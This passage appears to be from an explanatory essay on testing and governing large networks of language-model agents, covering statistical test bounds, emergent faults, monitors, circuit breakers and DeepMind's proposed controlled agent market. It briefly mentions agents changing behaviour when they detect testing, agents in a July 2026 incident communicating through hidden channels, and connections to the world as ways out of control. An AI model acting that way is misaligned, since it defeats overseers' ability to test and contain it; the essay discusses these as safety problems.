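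This kind of cutoff proof works only if the token is blank. If the token can carry messages, the ring can work as a computer, and Ichiro Suzuki proved in 1988 that the general question is then undecidable. Language-model agents send each other whole paragraphs, so the proof doesn't apply to them. In practice, small groups may also be a poor guide to larger ones. For example, in the opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, groups beyond a certain size could not feasibly agree.

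### What tests can establish

A group of 1,200 agents, about the number in the July 2026 incident, contains 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs and 2^1200 (about 10^361) subsets. Testing the pairs one at a time, for a minute each, would take about 500 days, and nobody could test every subset.

Tests of the whole group can still put an upper limit on its failure rate. If the group fails in a fraction p of all runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. After n clean runs, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A limit of 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. The calculation doesn't depend on how many agents or states the group has.

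It does assume that the tests resemble real use. An attacker will look for situations that random tests rarely include, and agents may change their behaviour if they can tell that someone is testing them. Even a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high, because it allows 1,000 failures in a million runs. By the same rule, finding no wrong certificates for 50 GPT-2 samples shows only that the error rate is probably below about 6%.

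A single run can also test many pairs of agents. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has one setting, such as internet access, that can be on or off. Each pair of agents has four combinations to try, which makes 2,877,600 in all. A covering array is a list of runs that includes every combination at least once. Mathematicians showed in 1973 how to find the shortest such list for on/off settings, and for 1,200 agents it has only 14 runs. Covering arrays can be very effective for testing ordinary software, because most failures depend on only a few settings. In a study published in 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues found no failure that required more than six settings.

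It isn't clear that the same is true of language-model agents. They can respond differently to the same settings, so trying a combination once may not reveal a problem. Their behaviour also depends on messages that the tester doesn't control.

How hard a fault is to find depends less on how many components it involves than on how often it occurs. Take ten components that are each on or off at random, and consider two possible faults:

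| The system fails when | Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| An odd number of components are on | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| All ten components are on | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |

Testing any nine components together won't reveal the parity fault, which makes it strongly emergent by Bar-Yam's standard, but five runs of the whole system will usually reveal it. Smaller groups do give some information about the other fault, because the system can't fail if any component in the group is off, but 1,023 out of 1,024 runs of the whole system will miss it. With 50 components, a tester would need more than 3 × 10^15 runs to find that fault. If someone knows the rule that causes the failure, symbolic model checking can find either fault without any runs.

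### How engineers treat emergence

Engineers who connect independent systems, such as factories, trading programs and power networks, have dealt with emergence for decades. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues call a phenomenon emergent if explaining it requires concepts that don't apply to the isolated parts. They cite Fromm's work, but their definition doesn't mention the number of states. They think emergent behaviour in such systems is always explainable in principle, but not always in practice, because engineers may not know how far the system extends, the exact timing of its interactions, or which hidden channels connect its parts.

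One of their examples is a seat reservation system. Type A processes lock the payment account and then the seat, while type B processes lock the seat and then the account. Any number of processes of the same type can run together without trouble. But if a type A process has locked the account when a type B process locks the seat, the two deadlock, each waiting forever for the other.

Kopetz and colleagues say that a deadlock is unpredictable "even in theory", because if two processes request a lock at exactly the same moment, the hardware may favour either one. They are right that nobody can predict when a particular deadlock will happen. But verification is concerned with whether one can happen, and anyone who has both programs can work that out.

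Engineers can also prevent deadlock by making every process request locks in the same order. Suppose the locks are numbered and a process may request only a lock with a higher number than any it holds. In a deadlock, each process in a circle would be waiting for a lock that the next one holds. The numbers of these locks would have to rise all the way round the circle, so the first lock would need a number higher than its own, which is impossible. This proof works for any number of processes and doesn't depend on what else they do.

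Unexpected problems are harder to handle. For these, Kopetz and colleagues recommend an independent monitor that checks the system's state rather than the processes that produce it, which makes the monitor much simpler. They think such a monitor, with no information about the trading programs, could have prevented the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, by halting trade within a millisecond. This is plausible for falling prices, but someone has to decide in advance which states are dangerous. Monitoring each agent separately would also miss a fault like the parity one.

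Some systems can tolerate parts that behave arbitrarily. Kopetz and colleagues describe a method for synchronising clocks that tolerates k faulty clocks if there are at least 3k + 1 clocks in total. With 1,200 clocks, up to 399 can fail. A similar design could protect a group of AI agents from a few bad members without anyone specifying how they might misbehave. But if all the agents are copies of one model, the same input could make most of them fail together.

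### Restricting the interactions

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply many of these ideas to AI agents in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They worry that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of specialised agents. Tests on single agents would miss this ability because no single agent would have it. The researchers propose that agents trade with each other in a controlled market with four layers of protection: the market's design, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation.

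The market would use approved gateways to separate agents from the open internet. "Circuit breakers" would slow or stop activity after warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions. Firewalls would divide the market into compartments, so that an agent that runs code couldn't directly contact one with access to data. This would make it harder for agents to combine their abilities, as in the example of the leaked files.

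Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that any one measure would be enough, and they say the layers should fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers independently misses one problem in ten, one in 10,000 gets past all of them, but if they all miss the same problems, one in ten does. Agents and monitors based on the same model might well share weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues also call for "formally verifiable certificates" that agents can resist attacks, but the competition results suggest that nobody can yet provide these for large language models.

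The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that verification has limits that better tools can't remove. He argues that nobody can be completely certain that a proof or program is correct, because the person or software checking it may make mistakes, and so may anything that checks the checker. He expects the problem to be worse for AI systems that learn or rewrite themselves, since they may have changed since someone verified them.

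The wrong answers in the competition support his first point. But the same limit applies to all of mathematics, and a small, separate program that checks each proof can make errors much less likely. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require proofs that such a program can check. His point about systems that change is more serious, because a proof about a network's current parameters does not cover the network after further training.

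Some proofs avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the agents are like. Suppose every payment by a group of agents has to go through a short program that keeps a daily total and blocks any payment that would take the total above £1,000. The total starts at zero and can never pass the limit, so the group can't spend more than £1,000 a day. This holds for any number of agents, whatever they learn or say to each other.

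The proof assumes that agents can't change the program or pay in some other way. The July 2026 agents communicated through the kind of hidden channel that worries Kopetz and colleagues. Restrictions also make agents less useful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the market is valuable only if it can affect the outside world, and that every connection to the world is a possible way out. They add that human reviewers might not keep up with the number of decisions.

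They still suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because overseers can regulate the exchanges between agents more easily than a network's internal workings. The argument is most convincing for things a simple program can measure, such as payments, access to files and the number of messages. A program can check that a payment is below £1,000, but nobody knows how to write one that can always determine whether the payment is part of a fraud.
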